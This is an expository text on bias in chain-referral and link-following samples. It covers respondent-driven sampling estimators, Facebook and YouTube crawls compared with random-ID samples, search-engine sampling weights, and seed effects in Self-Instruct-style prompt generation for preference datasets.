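Yan and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 10,000 samples of 1,000 people, with an average of two recruits per person. The estimates had two peaks, one for each kind of seed, with the true value of 50% between them. A researcher who runs the survey once gets a single estimate and cannot tell from it that the other kind of seed would probably have led to the other peak.

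### Least-squares weights

*Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling* (Roch and Rohe, 2017) proposes weighting people by their position in the recruitment tree. Generalized least squares uses the correlations between participants' answers to find the weights, summing to one, that minimize the estimate's variance.

In the two-group model, a recruit's expected value is 0.9 times the recruiter's value plus 0.1 times the population average. Subtracting 0.9 times the recruiter's value from the recruit's therefore leaves a remainder whose expected value is a tenth of the population average, whichever group the recruiter belongs to. The estimate essentially adds up these remainders and rescales the total, which explains its weights.

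Before rescaling, each person after the seed thus gets a weight of 1 as a recruit, minus 0.9 for every person they recruited. The weight is 1 for someone who recruited nobody, 0.1 for someone who recruited one person, and −0.8 for someone who recruited two. The subtraction cancels what recruits have in common with their recruiters, but negative weights can push an estimate of a proportion above 100%, in which case Yan and colleagues suggest capping it.

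They proved that in this model the least-squares estimate approaches a normal distribution that doesn't depend on the seed, so the two peaks merge into one. In large samples, its variance is still (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) times that of an estimate from a random sample. For λ = 0.9 the ratio is 19, so 1,000 participants give about the same precision as 53 randomly chosen people.

The method also requires the correlations between participants, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same sample. Yan and colleagues compared the method with the Volz-Heckathorn estimator on 25 friendship networks from American schools, drawing 500 students at a time to estimate the share in high school. The distribution of Volz-Heckathorn estimates had two peaks in all 25 networks. Least squares estimates were roughly normally distributed when the calculation used the full network, except where the divide between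 middle and high school was extreme. When the calculation used only the sample, the distribution was not close to normal for some networks.

### Simulated surveys with biased seeds

The random-walk model lets people take part repeatedly, which real surveys forbid. Gile and Handcock therefore tested the Volz-Heckathorn estimator on simulated surveys that followed real survey rules. They generated 1,000 networks for each set of conditions. In the standard version, each network had 1,000 people, a fifth of them infected, with an average of seven contacts each. Two infected people were five times as likely to be linked as an infected and an uninfected person. Each survey started from ten seeds, let each participant recruit up to two people, and stopped at 500 participants.

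They chose the seeds in three ways: without regard to infection, only from infected people, or only from uninfected people. Seeds chosen without regard to infection caused no appreciable bias. Infected seeds made the estimates too high and uninfected seeds made them too low. The bias was larger with infected seeds, which is unsurprising, since their infection rate of 100% is much further from the true 20% than 0% is.

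Longer chains reduced the bias. Surveys that reached 500 people in six waves from six seeds were less biased than those that took four waves from 20 seeds. More seeds help if they are varied, but 20 seeds of the same kind only shorten the chains.

Stronger homophily made the estimates more biased and more variable. When Gile and Handcock made a link between two infected people 13 times as likely as a link between an infected and an uninfected person, the variance rose to 3.5 times its previous level, even with unbiased seeds. Their link probabilities imply that λ rose from about 0.44 to 0.71. When each participant recruits two others, the critical threshold is also about 0.71, so the test was demanding, though far milder than the two-group example with λ = 0.9.

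Dropping the seeds and the first wave almost eliminated the bias, but dropping the second wave as well produced a bias in the opposite direction. Chains from infected seeds recruit many infected people early, and participants can't take part again, so discarding the early waves removes those people from the estimate.

When participants were 20% more likely to give a coupon to an infected contact than to an uninfected one, this added a similar upward bias to the estimates under all three ways of choosing seeds. Degree weights can't correct for this preference because they assume that every contact is equally likely to receive a coupon. A search engine that ranks popular posts higher would presumably cause the same kind of error.

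### When the sample uses up the population

The ban on taking part twice causes another problem when a survey reaches a large part of its population. Inclusion probabilities are then more equal than they would be if they were proportional to degree, and if the survey reaches everyone, they are all 1.

Suppose two people are drawn without replacement from a group of three with degrees of 4, 1 and 1, with chances proportional to degree. The first person's chance of inclusion is 4/6 + 2 × (1/6 × 4/5) = 0.93, and each of the others has a chance of 0.53. The well-connected person is therefore 1.75 times as likely to be included as each of the others, but the Volz-Heckathorn weights are based on a ratio of four, so they give that person too little weight.

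In the simulations, this mattered when infected and uninfected people had different numbers of contacts. When Gile and Handcock gave infected people three times as many contacts on average as uninfected people and sampled half the population, even the highest estimates were more than three percentage points below the true value of 20%. When they sampled 95% of the population, every estimate was less than half the true value, and the plain average would have been more accurate.

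Gile later developed the successive-sampling estimator to correct for this. It models the survey as a series of draws without replacement, as in the example of three people, and calculates inclusion probabilities from the reported degrees and the population size, which the researcher has to know or guess. A dataset builder who searches a complete archive could find the population size by counting the items.

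Despite this problem, excluding repeat participants helped the chains spread. When Gile and Handcock allowed repeats, bias and variance were both much greater, because a chain could keep returning to the same infected people. Removing duplicates while gathering prompts may similarly force a chain away from its seeds, if the builder keeps searching from the new items.

### Tests on real networks

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated surveys on 85 networks that other researchers had mapped. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug users or their partners, and the other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. Goel and Salganik ran 10,000 surveys per network, each starting from ten seeds and stopping at 500 participants. The simulations assumed ideal conditions, with seeds drawn in proportion to degree,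 random referrals, and accurate reports of degree.

Under these conditions, the average bias was negligible, at less than 0.05 percentage points, but the variance was large. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs, where it ranged from 5.7 to 58.3 depending on the trait. Researchers planning such surveys had typically assumed a design effect below 1.5, and never above 2.5. With a design effect of 10, a survey of 500 people is as precise as a random sample of 50.

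The usual confidence intervals understated the uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but for the median trait it did so only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

Weighting by degree made surprisingly little difference. In the schools, the median total error was 2.6 percentage points with weights and 2.5 without them. Most traits had almost no correlation with degree, so oversampling well-connected students added little error. In Colorado Springs, the weights helped for three traits that were more common among well-connected people, reducing the error by 6 points for the share of drug dealers, 9 for sex workers and 13 for unemployed people. Even for these traits, the design effect remained above 10.

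The same reasoning applies to prompts. Correcting for how many searches return each post would change the estimated share of medical questions only if medical questions turn up in unusually many or few searches.

### Household heads in Uganda

A simulation can't show whom real participants choose to recruit. In one early field test, researchers used email to survey 159 undergraduates from a university population of about 13,000. Goel and Salganik report that the estimates for 13 traits were generally within five percentage points of the true values. Five points is a large margin for most of these traits, which applied to fewer than 10% of students.

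McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, ran a more demanding test in 25 villages in rural Uganda. An existing study had data on all 2,402 male heads of household there. The researchers started from ten of these men, chosen to vary in village, age and tribe, and offered soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar for each interview and each successful recruitment. In 54 days, they reached 927 men through chains of 3 to 16 waves.

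The sample was largely representative, but it had too few young and wealthy men. The table compares some of the true shares with those in the sample and with the Volz-Heckathorn estimates.

| Group | Population | Sample | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 20.2% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Aged 50 or over | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Highest socioeconomic group | 25.7% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Lowest socioeconomic group | 21.4% | 26.6% | 29.0% |
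| HIV-positive | 6.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Weighting improved only the last of these five figures. The researchers also tried an older estimator that accounts for referrals between groups. Depending on the estimator and sample size, 31–37% of weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the unweighted sample, and 50–74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

The chains favoured well-connected men, as the theory predicts. Recruits reported an average of 12.1 contacts, compared with an estimated 9.2 for the whole population. But the underrepresented groups didn't have markedly fewer contacts, so degree didn't explain their underrepresentation. Interviews suggested instead that some participants didn't regard young unmarried men as heads of household, and that a bar of soap was probably a weaker incentive for wealthier men.

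When McCreesh and colleagues instead calculated weights from the known characteristics of the whole population, 87% of the estimates for the full sample improved. The sample could therefore produce better estimates, but only with information that ordinary surveys of hidden populations don't have.

Recruiters can supply some of that information. In a 2013 follow-up, *Respondent Driven Sampling: Determinants of Recruitment and a Method to Improve Point Estimation*, McCreesh, Copas and colleagues used recruiters' descriptions of the men they had offered coupons to. Weighting for which of those men came to an interview reduced the error on socioeconomic status by 38% but had little effect on the estimates for age or HIV status.

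This was a single survey of a well-connected population whose members had no reason to hide. The researchers suggest that it may be a best case, since people in stigmatised groups could be harder to recruit evenly. For dataset builders, the result suggests that a long chain can reach hundreds of items and still miss some kinds of item for reasons unrelated to degree.

### Why the sample doesn't reveal its own homophily

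Measuring homophily from the survey itself would help researchers decide whether to trust the estimate. An obvious measure is how often recruiters and recruits belong to the same group, but this can be high for two reasons. People may mostly know others like themselves, which is homophily, or they may know a mixture and prefer to give coupons to people like themselves, which is preferential recruitment.

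Crawford and colleagues proved that survey data generally can't separate the two, or determine the size of either. Suppose a participant has eight contacts, was recruited by one of them, and recruited two others. Researchers don't know where the other five links lead, so many different networks are consistent with the same recruitment tree and reported degrees.

The Hartford survey made it possible to check how much uncertainty this causes, because its researchers had also asked participants to name their contacts, which gave a nearly complete map of the participants' links to 2,626 people. On that map, participants recruited people of their own gender 0.4 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random among their available contacts. The ordinary survey data alone were consistent with anything from 19 points less often to 53 points more often. For homophily by gender, measured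 as a correlation, the true value was 0.009 and the possible range was −0.078 to 0.098.

Homophily and preferential recruitment both make a chain slower to leave its starting group, so the distinction between them matters less for predicting how long the seeds' influence will last than for weighting. Degree weights remain valid in a long chain if homophily is the only cause, but preferential recruitment makes them wrong.

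Referral rates between groups don't alone determine how precise an estimate is. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) compares two simulated networks with identical referral rates between groups. With samples of 5,000, the design effect was 2.0 in one network and 29.3 in the other, but a standard formula that uses only the referral rates gave the same variance for both.

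Dataset builders who chain through a search function can measure homophily more directly than survey researchers can. They can record every result of every search and count how often a search returns items of the same kind as the one it started from.

### One wave of 25 similar items

The two-group model gives a rough idea of what happens when a builder takes 25 similar items for each popular seed and stops after one wave, as in SHP. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for SHP.

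Suppose that half the questions in a forum are about curiosities and half are about practical problems. Curiosities attract more votes, so they make up 90% of the 1,000 seeds. Each search result has a 95% chance of being the same kind of question as its seed. The expected share of curiosities among the results is then

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

A single wave lowers the share from 90% to 86%, when the true share is 50%. Taking 100 results per seed instead of 25 would leave it at 86%, if the chance of a match stayed the same. Further waves would lower it slowly, to 64% in the tenth wave and 55% in the twentieth.

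The extra items also add little precision about the mix of questions. Even if the seeds were a random sample of the forum, the 25 results from one seed would mostly be the same kind of question as the seed. Under the model, a seed and its 25 results provide about as much information about the mix as 1.2 independently chosen questions, so the whole collection of 26,000 would provide as much as roughly 1,200. The additional questions could still be useful for training a reward model, because it can learn more from a question than which of the two kinds it belongs to.

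A builder who had recorded the search results could try to estimate the mix of questions at which a longer chain would settle. If 5% of the results from each kind of seed are of the other kind, the chain settles at an even split. If the rate is instead 7% for practical seeds and still 5% for curiosities, it settles at 0.07/(0.05 + 0.07), or 58% curiosities. The collection has only 100 practical seeds from which to measure the first rate, and these are popular questions, whose neighbours may differ from those of ordinary practical questions.

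## Crawls of Facebook and YouTube checked against random samples

Researchers have sampled Facebook users and YouTube videos by following links from one user or video to the next, much as referral surveys follow friendships. Researchers also drew random samples from both sites by guessing IDs, which let them measure the bias in the link-following samples.

### Random user IDs on Facebook

In April and May 2009, Facebook identified each user by a 32-bit number, which allowed about 4.3 billion IDs for some 200 million users. For *A Walk in Facebook* (2009), Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues generated 18.5 million random numbers in this range and checked whether each one belonged to a user. About 1.2 million did. They discarded 228,000 users who had no friends, because no crawl could have reached them, and kept the other 984,000.

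Statisticians call this method rejection sampling. Every number was equally likely to come up, so every user was too, even though Facebook had assigned the numbers unevenly. The method became impractical soon afterwards, when Facebook switched to 64-bit IDs. After that, random guesses would almost never have matched a user.

During the same weeks, the researchers crawled Facebook's friendship links using several methods. For each method they ran 28 crawls of 81,000 steps from the same randomly chosen users, so popular seeds can't explain any bias in the results.

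A breadth-first crawl visits the seed's friends, then their friends, and so on, in the order it discovers them. A plain random walk moves from each user to one randomly chosen friend and may revisit users. The reweighted walk uses the same visits but weights each one by one divided by the user's number of friends, as in the Volz-Heckathorn estimator for referral surveys.

| Method | Mean number of friends | Distinct users |
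|---|---|---|
| Random IDs | 94.1 | 984,000 |
| Breadth-first crawl | 323.9 | 2.20 million |
| Plain random walk | 338.0 | 2.19 million |
| Reweighted walk | 93.9 | 2.19 million |
| Metropolis-Hastings walk | 95.2 | 957,000 |

The breadth-first crawl and the plain walk each reached over two million people, but both overstated the mean number of friends more than threefold. Their medians were even further off, at 208 and 234 friends, compared with 38 in the random sample.

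A few well-connected users are enough to cause an error of this size. Suppose that nine users in ten have 10 friends and the tenth has 100, so the true mean is 19. Of every 190 links to these users, 100 lead to the popular one. Once the walk has settled, it spends 53% of its steps at users with 100 friends, and the mean along the walk is 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 10, or about 57. Weighting each visit by one over the user's number of friends brings the estimate back to 19.

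### Changing the walk instead of the weights

The Metropolis-Hastings walk avoids the need for weights by sometimes staying at the current user. At a user with k friends, it picks one friend at random. If that friend has k or fewer friends, the walk moves there. If the friend has m friends, where m is greater than k, the walk moves with probability k/m and otherwise counts the current user again.

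If a user with 10 friends is friends with a user with 100, the walk is as likely to move from the first to the second as from the second to the first. From the first user, it picks the second with probability 1/10 and accepts the move with probability 10/100, for a combined probability of 1/100. From the second, it picks the first with probability 1/100 and always accepts. Moves between the two therefore cancel out when the walk is equally likely to be at either user. The same is true of every pair of friends, so the walk eventually visits all users equally often.

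Because of the refusals, the Metropolis-Hastings walks reached fewer than half as many distinct users as the plain walks, and they needed more samples than the reweighted walk to achieve the same accuracy. Gjoka and colleagues still preferred them for the dataset they released, because people who used it without knowing about the weights would get correct results. Similarly, if the builder of a preference dataset publishes weights in a separate column, some people will probably ignore them.

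### Account age and home region

Besides overrepresenting users with many friends, the breadth-first crawl and the plain walk reached too many users with low IDs, which surprised Gjoka and colleagues. These users had generally joined earlier, so they'd had more time to make friends. A collection of heavily linked forum posts could overrepresent old posts in the same way, even if its builder didn't select for age.

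Geography caused a different problem, because a walk could spend a long time among users from one region. One Metropolis-Hastings walk gave an estimate roughly twice the true share of users in the New York network, although all 28 walks combined gave an excellent estimate. A single walk also needed at least 10,000 steps to be likely to estimate the mean number of friends within 10%, while the 28 walks together did about as well after fewer than 100 steps each. The researchers discarded the first 6,000 steps of every walk to reduce the influence of the seeds.

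A known bias can also be useful. In *Walking on a Graph with a Magnifying Glass*, Kurant, Gjoka and colleagues (2011) steered a walk towards college students, who made up 3.5% of Facebook users, and then corrected for the steering. They estimated college sizes as accurately as with an ordinary reweighted walk, using 13 to 15 times fewer samples. A dataset builder who needs many examples of a rare kind of prompt could likewise oversample it, if the selection probabilities are known.

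### Why a breadth-first crawl is harder to correct

Clusters of friends can make a random walk take longer to converge, but once it has, it visits users in proportion to their degree. Researchers therefore need only each visited user's degree to correct the bias.

A breadth-first crawl visits each user at most once, so its bias shrinks as it covers more of the network, as in a referral survey that gradually exhausts its population. At first the crawl favours well-connected users as strongly as a random walk does. After that, the weights needed to correct the bias depend on how much of the network the crawl has covered and on the network's structure.

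Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2011), in *Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling*, calculated these weights for a network in which everyone has a fixed number of friends but the links are otherwise random. They gave each end of each link a random time between 0 and 1, and let the crawl discover users in the order of these times. A user with k friends is still undiscovered at time t only if all k times are later than t, which has probability (1 − t)^k. The inclusion probability is therefore

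π = 1 − (1 − t)^k.

The researcher finds t from the fraction of the network the crawl has covered, which requires knowing the population size. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example, in which 90% of users have 10 friends and 10% have 100.

| Share of all users visited | Chance of inclusion with 10 friends | Chance of inclusion with 100 friends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
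| 15% | 9.6% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 69% | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 |

Real networks are not arranged at random, and on Facebook this made the correction for breadth-first crawls less accurate. The true mean was 94.1 friends. The corrected mean was 85.4 from the 28 breadth-first crawls and 72.7 from one large crawl of 1.19 million users. Both are much closer than the uncorrected figures, but the reweighted walk came within 0.2 of the true mean. The correction did better on most of nine other networks for which the researchers had complete data, including email, web and trust networks.

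The large crawl started from a single random user and had an uncorrected mean of 285.9, lower than the 323.9 from the 28 short crawls. In an earlier paper, *On the bias of BFS*, Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2010) attributed the difference to the large crawl's length, because one long crawl should be less biased than many short ones with the same total size. But their model predicted a difference of only 0.4 (328.7 versus 329.1), since both kinds of crawl covered less than 1% of Facebook. The later paper has a more convincing explanation. The large crawl probably began in a sparsely connected part of Facebook, which still affected its average after more than a million users.

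Researchers can correct a breadth-first crawl without a model of the network. If the crawl starts from one random user in a population of N and stops after one wave, a user with k friends is in the sample when the seed was that user or any of those friends. The inclusion probability is therefore (k + 1)/N, however the rest of the network is arranged. With more waves, researchers would have to count everyone within that many links of each sampled user, which means crawling far beyond the sample. Kurant and colleagues found that estimators of this kind vary too much to be useful in practice. They also need seeds drawn with known probabilities, so they can't correct a crawl that started from a list of popular items.

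### YouTube crawls from the most-viewed lists

In an early study of YouTube, *Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing*, Cheng, Dale and Liu (2007) started with 189 popular videos, taken from lists such as "Most Viewed" and "Top Rated" in February 2007. They then followed links to related videos, which had similar titles, descriptions or tags. YouTube displayed at most 20 of these at once. A breadth-first crawl of more than four waves found about 750,000 videos in five days. Repeated crawls until the end of April brought the total to 2.7 million, or about 6% of the estimated number on the site.

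The Stanford Human Preferences dataset was collected in much the same way, but collection stopped after one wave. Cheng and colleagues considered their sample representative because most of the videos were within ten clicks of the homepage and were therefore generally active. This suggests that the crawl found videos people watched, but it doesn't show that those videos were typical. Another warning sign was that uploads in their data appeared to fall steeply from March 2007. They explained that the crawler was unlikely to find the newest videos because few others linked to them yet.

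### Guessing video IDs

YouTube video IDs have 11 characters, which allows about 18 quintillion possible IDs, far too many to find videos by guessing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling*, discovered by accident that searching for the first few characters of a possible ID in a certain format returned the videos whose IDs began with those characters followed by a hyphen. Because YouTube assigned IDs at random, a hyphen in that position was unrelated to a video's content or popularity.

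Random prefixes therefore gave them a random sample of videos. They checked whether the search was complete by looking for videos from three existing collections, and it missed at most 0.3% of those with a hyphen in the right place. In the random sample, 14% of videos had more than 1,000 views, compared with 89% in an earlier collection of 933,000 videos gathered through related-video links.

Karkulahti and Kangasharju (2015), in *Youtube Revisited*, made a more direct comparison. In early 2014 they collected five million videos using random strings and another five million by following related videos, taking up to 50 per video and continuing to the fourth level. They started the crawl from a randomly selected video, not a popular one.

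| | Related-video crawl | Random IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Median views | 19,217 | 81 |
| Mean views | 260,019 | 16,260 |
| Median length | 247 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Largest category | Music | People & Blogs |

The median video in the crawl had 237 times as many views as the median video in the random sample. Since the crawl didn't start from a popular video, the links must have led to popular ones. Karkulahti and Kangasharju suspected that YouTube preferred to suggest videos with more views than average. The crawl also contained up to three times as many very recent videos. The crawl's median video was also longer, which fits its larger share of music videos, since these typically last three to five minutes.

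The difference in categories should be read with some caution. YouTube puts a first upload in People & Blogs if the uploader doesn't choose a category, so some of the videos there could have belonged elsewhere.

According to Karkulahti and Kangasharju, Cheng and colleagues later worried that their crawl favoured popular videos, so they compared it with YouTube's list of recently added videos. They were reassured because both sets had a long tail of less popular videos. But the list also favoured popular videos. When Karkulahti and Kangasharju collected videos from it, the median video had 461 views after 30 days, more than five times the median for random videos of all ages. If two samples may both favour popular items, their agreement is weak evidence that either is representative.

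The correction that worked on Facebook doesn't work for YouTube's related videos because it requires mutual links. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, more than half of the videos listed as related to a given video didn't list it in return.

### What people upload and what they watch

In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample of YouTube videos by guessing complete IDs. If YouTube had a billion videos, a simple guess would succeed once in 18.4 billion tries (Zuckerman, 2023, *How big is YouTube?*). The team found shortcuts that made guessing about 32,000 times as efficient, and collected more than 10,000 videos over several months. The median video in the sample had 39 views.

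The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) describes a random sample in which 13% of videos had more than 1,000 views, 4.9% had none, and 72.6% had no comments. The sample included homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings and barely audible three-second clips of ceremonies. About a third of the videos with a detectable language were in English. The researchers watched some of the videos and classed nearly 30% of those as about video games, although uploaders had put less than 13% of the full sample in the gaming category.

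In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) used this sample to check the much faster prefix method and found the results similar enough to rely on it. They now publish statistics from new prefix samples. In one of these samples, about two thirds of videos have fewer than 150 views. Updating the samples has become harder because YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests, which the researchers attribute partly to companies collecting videos to train AI models.

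Random samples can also show differences between groups of uploaders. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) compared videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. According to a summary by Zheng and colleagues, the Hindi videos were much newer and shorter than the others, and more often in the education and entertainment categories. If related videos tend to share a language, a chain that starts from English videos would take a long time to reflect these differences.

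The crawls misrepresented what people upload but described what people watch more accurately. In Karkulahti and Kangasharju's data, music had the most views in both the crawl and the random sample, followed by entertainment and comedy, and each category's share of views was very similar in the two. Viewing is concentrated on a small fraction of videos. The research firm Omdia estimates that the least-watched 99% account for only 9% of viewing time, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026).

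A random sample of uploads is a poor way to study viewing, because the result depends on a handful of videos. In the sample used in *Dialing for Videos*, 16 videos had more than half of all the views. A preference dataset may need a different target from either uploads or views, because a chatbot has to answer the questions that people ask. A forum question with a million readers might have occurred to very few of them, so popularity with readers is a good basis for choosing prompts only to the extent that it reflects how often people would ask the same thing.

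### Correcting a sample drawn through a search engine

A dataset builder who can't guess IDs may still be able to use a search engine. In 2006, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich proposed ways to use one to draw what Zhou and colleagues describe as a "near-uniform" sample of documents, under certain assumptions about the engine. A document's chance of selection depends on how many of the possible queries return it, so a builder who can count those queries can correct the bias.

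Suppose a forum has four posts, A, B, C and D, and the last two are about medicine. A collector has four queries, each of which returns two posts. The first two queries return A and B, the third returns A and C, and the fourth returns A and D. The collector repeatedly picks a query at random and then picks one of its two results at random. The table gives the expected results of 800 draws.

| Post | Medical | Queries that return it | Expected draws | Draws divided by queries |
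|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| B | No | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| D | Yes | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Half of the posts are medical, but only a quarter of the draws are. Weighting each draw by one over the number of queries that return the post gives the correct share, 200/400 or 50%. As with degree weights, these weights only need to reflect the posts' relative chances of selection.

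Counting queries is enough here because every query returns the same number of posts. If the fourth query returned only D, the collector would select D whenever it drew that query. D would then have a one-in-four chance of selection on each draw, the same as B, even though two queries return B. In general, each query that returns a post contributes one divided by the number of posts it returns, and the post's weight is one divided by the sum of these contributions.

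The weights change again if the collector keeps every result and removes duplicates, as dataset builders usually do. Suppose the collector runs two of the original four queries, chosen at random. Of the six possible pairs of queries, all six return A, five return B, three return C and three return D. The inclusion probabilities are therefore 1, 5/6, 1/2 and 1/2, so C should count twice as much as A rather than four times as much.

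Both corrections depend on queries that the collector didn't run. If post C appeared in one of two searches, the collector still doesn't know how many of the other queries would have returned it. With a simple keyword search, the collector can often work this out by checking which queries on the list match the post's text. With a similarity search that starts from other posts, the collector would have to run the remaining searches or search a copy of the collection.

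The method depends on choosing queries at random, and searching only from popular posts removes that randomness. If a dataset builder always searches from the same 1,000 top posts, each post is either certain to appear or certain not to. Counting how many of those searches returned a post can show how much the results overlap, but it can't make them representative of the rest of the forum. Drawing queries at random from a broad list, such as words from a dictionary, would avoid this problem.

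Cut-off result lists cause another error. A post may match a query but rank too low to be returned, so matching on text alone would overstate its chance of selection. Zhou and colleagues avoided cut-offs by choosing prefixes long enough to return fewer than ten videos each, below YouTube's limit of 30. They also didn't need to weight the videos by popularity, because each video with a hyphen in the right position matched only one prefix of a given length, except for prefixes that differed only in capitalization, which the search ignored.

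A correction is possible only if the collector keeps the full list of possible queries and the probability of choosing each one. For every query run, the records should include its exact wording, the date, any filters, the IDs of all results in order (including posts an earlier query had already found), and whether the engine cut the list off. The date matters because the same query may return different posts after the engine's ranking changes. If the collector keeps only some of the results, the records should also include the rule for choosing them. These records take up little space.

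## Prompts that language models generate from seed prompts

A search can only find prompts that somebody has already written. To get more, many developers show a language model a few existing prompts and ask it to write similar ones. If the new prompts then serve as examples for the next batch, the collection grows by chaining, much as a survey sample grows when participants recruit their friends. But the model invents each prompt it adds instead of drawing from a population that already exists.

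### Self-Instruct and its 175 seeds

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, introduced a procedure that later projects still follow. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then repeated these steps:

1. Pick eight instructions as examples, six from the human-written seeds and two that the model wrote earlier.
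2. Show them to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which continues the list with new instructions.
3. Have GPT-3 write an answer to each new instruction, and an input if the task needs one.
4. Add the new instruction to the pool unless it is too similar to one already there.

The similarity test uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. For two texts of equal length, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in each text. "Write a short poem about a goldfish" and "Write a short poem about a cat" share six words out of seven, which gives 0.86. The program accepted a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool, so if the goldfish prompt were already there, it would reject the cat prompt. It would accept "Compose brief verses on a pet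 fish", which shares only the word "a" with the goldfish prompt and scores 0.14. The filter therefore removes repeated wording but can let the same request through many times in different words.

The program also discarded instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 could only handle text. Such rules give whole kinds of prompt an inclusion probability of zero. *SeRL* (2025), which trains models on reasoning problems, uses the same threshold and also filters by keyword. Its forbidden words include "file", "map" and "draw", so a rule like this would also remove a question about how to file a tax return.

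The full run produced 52,445 instructions. To measure their diversity, Wang and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each instruction, which worked for about half of them. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set. They also compared each instruction with the most similar seed and found that many overlapped little with it. An expert who checked 200 instructions judged that 92% described a valid task but that only 58% of the answers were correct.

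These results show that GPT-3 wrote varied instructions and didn't just copy the seeds. Determining whether the mix of topics resembled what people ask for would require a comparison with real requests. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9.

### Seeds that keep coming back

At every step, Self-Instruct takes six of the eight examples in its prompt from the original seeds. The seeds therefore keep influencing new prompts directly, whereas in an ordinary referral chain they recruit only once and their influence fades over later waves.

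A simple model with invented figures shows what this does. Suppose that 10% of the seeds are about programming, and that the language model would write about programming 30% of the time if it had no examples. Each new instruction has an 80% chance of taking its topic from one of the eight examples, picked at random, and a 20% chance of following the model's own tendency. The long-run share of programming among generated instructions, g, then satisfies

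g = 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × g) + 0.2 × 0.30,

which gives g = 15%. If all eight examples came from earlier outputs, the share would drift to 30%. Permanent seeds thus hold the generated prompts near the seeds' proportions, while a chain without them ends at the model's own. Neither share has to match what users want.

The choice of seeds therefore matters a great deal, and many projects have used the same 175. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Japanese dataset that began with a translation of these seeds. Two native speakers corrected the translation, but the tasks were still the ones a laboratory in Seattle had chosen. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the same seeds to generate 15,000 instructions with newer models. If such datasets resemble one another, the shared seeds may be the reason.

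### From generated prompts to preference pairs

Self-Instruct produces only one answer per prompt, so its output is not yet preference data. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model both to write the answers and to judge them.

Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 seed prompts from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They kept only opening messages in English with the highest quality ranking. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts from eight examples at a time. As in Self-Instruct, six of the examples were seeds and two were generated prompts, and the new prompts went through the same kinds of filter. The model in training then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. They trained the model on 3,964 such pairs,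 then used the improved model to make 6,942 more for another round.

The judging step also filters prompts, because a prompt enters the dataset only if its responses receive different scores. In a variant without training examples for judging, the model tended to give every response a 4, so the same number of generated prompts yielded 541 pairs instead of 3,964. Even with a better judge, an easy question that the model answers correctly four times is likely to be excluded.

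A plot of the prompts by similarity showed that the generated ones overlapped well with the seeds, as Yuan and colleagues wanted. But prompts that stay close to the seeds also share their gaps. Over the two rounds of preference training, scores on MT-Bench, a test that grades answers out of ten, rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for other subjects, such as writing and the humanities. The researchers suspected that mathematics, coding and reasoning improved less because Open Assistant had too few reasoning prompts.

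This is a plausible example of seeds limiting what a model learns, but they didn't test it by changing the seeds. A model that is weak at mathematics may also be a poor judge of mathematical answers, in which case more mathematics prompts would help less than expected.

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes prompts generated by a language model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered its 63,967 prompts from six public sources. They drew 10,000 (16%) at random from Evol-Instruct, a collection in which a language model rewrites existing instructions, often to make them harder. For each prompt, they collected responses from four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 score the responses. Researchers still train on the dataset, for example in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).

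The 10,000 prompts were drawn at random, so they are a fair sample of Evol-Instruct, but this doesn't show how well Evol-Instruct represents what users ask. Because the rewriting tends to make prompts more complex, they are probably harder on average than ordinary requests.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports the results of training a model on UltraFeedback prompts from one source at a time. Two of the sources, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, contributed almost equal numbers of prompts.

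| Training prompts | Number | Reasoning | Coding | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 58.1 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 58.6 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 61.0 |

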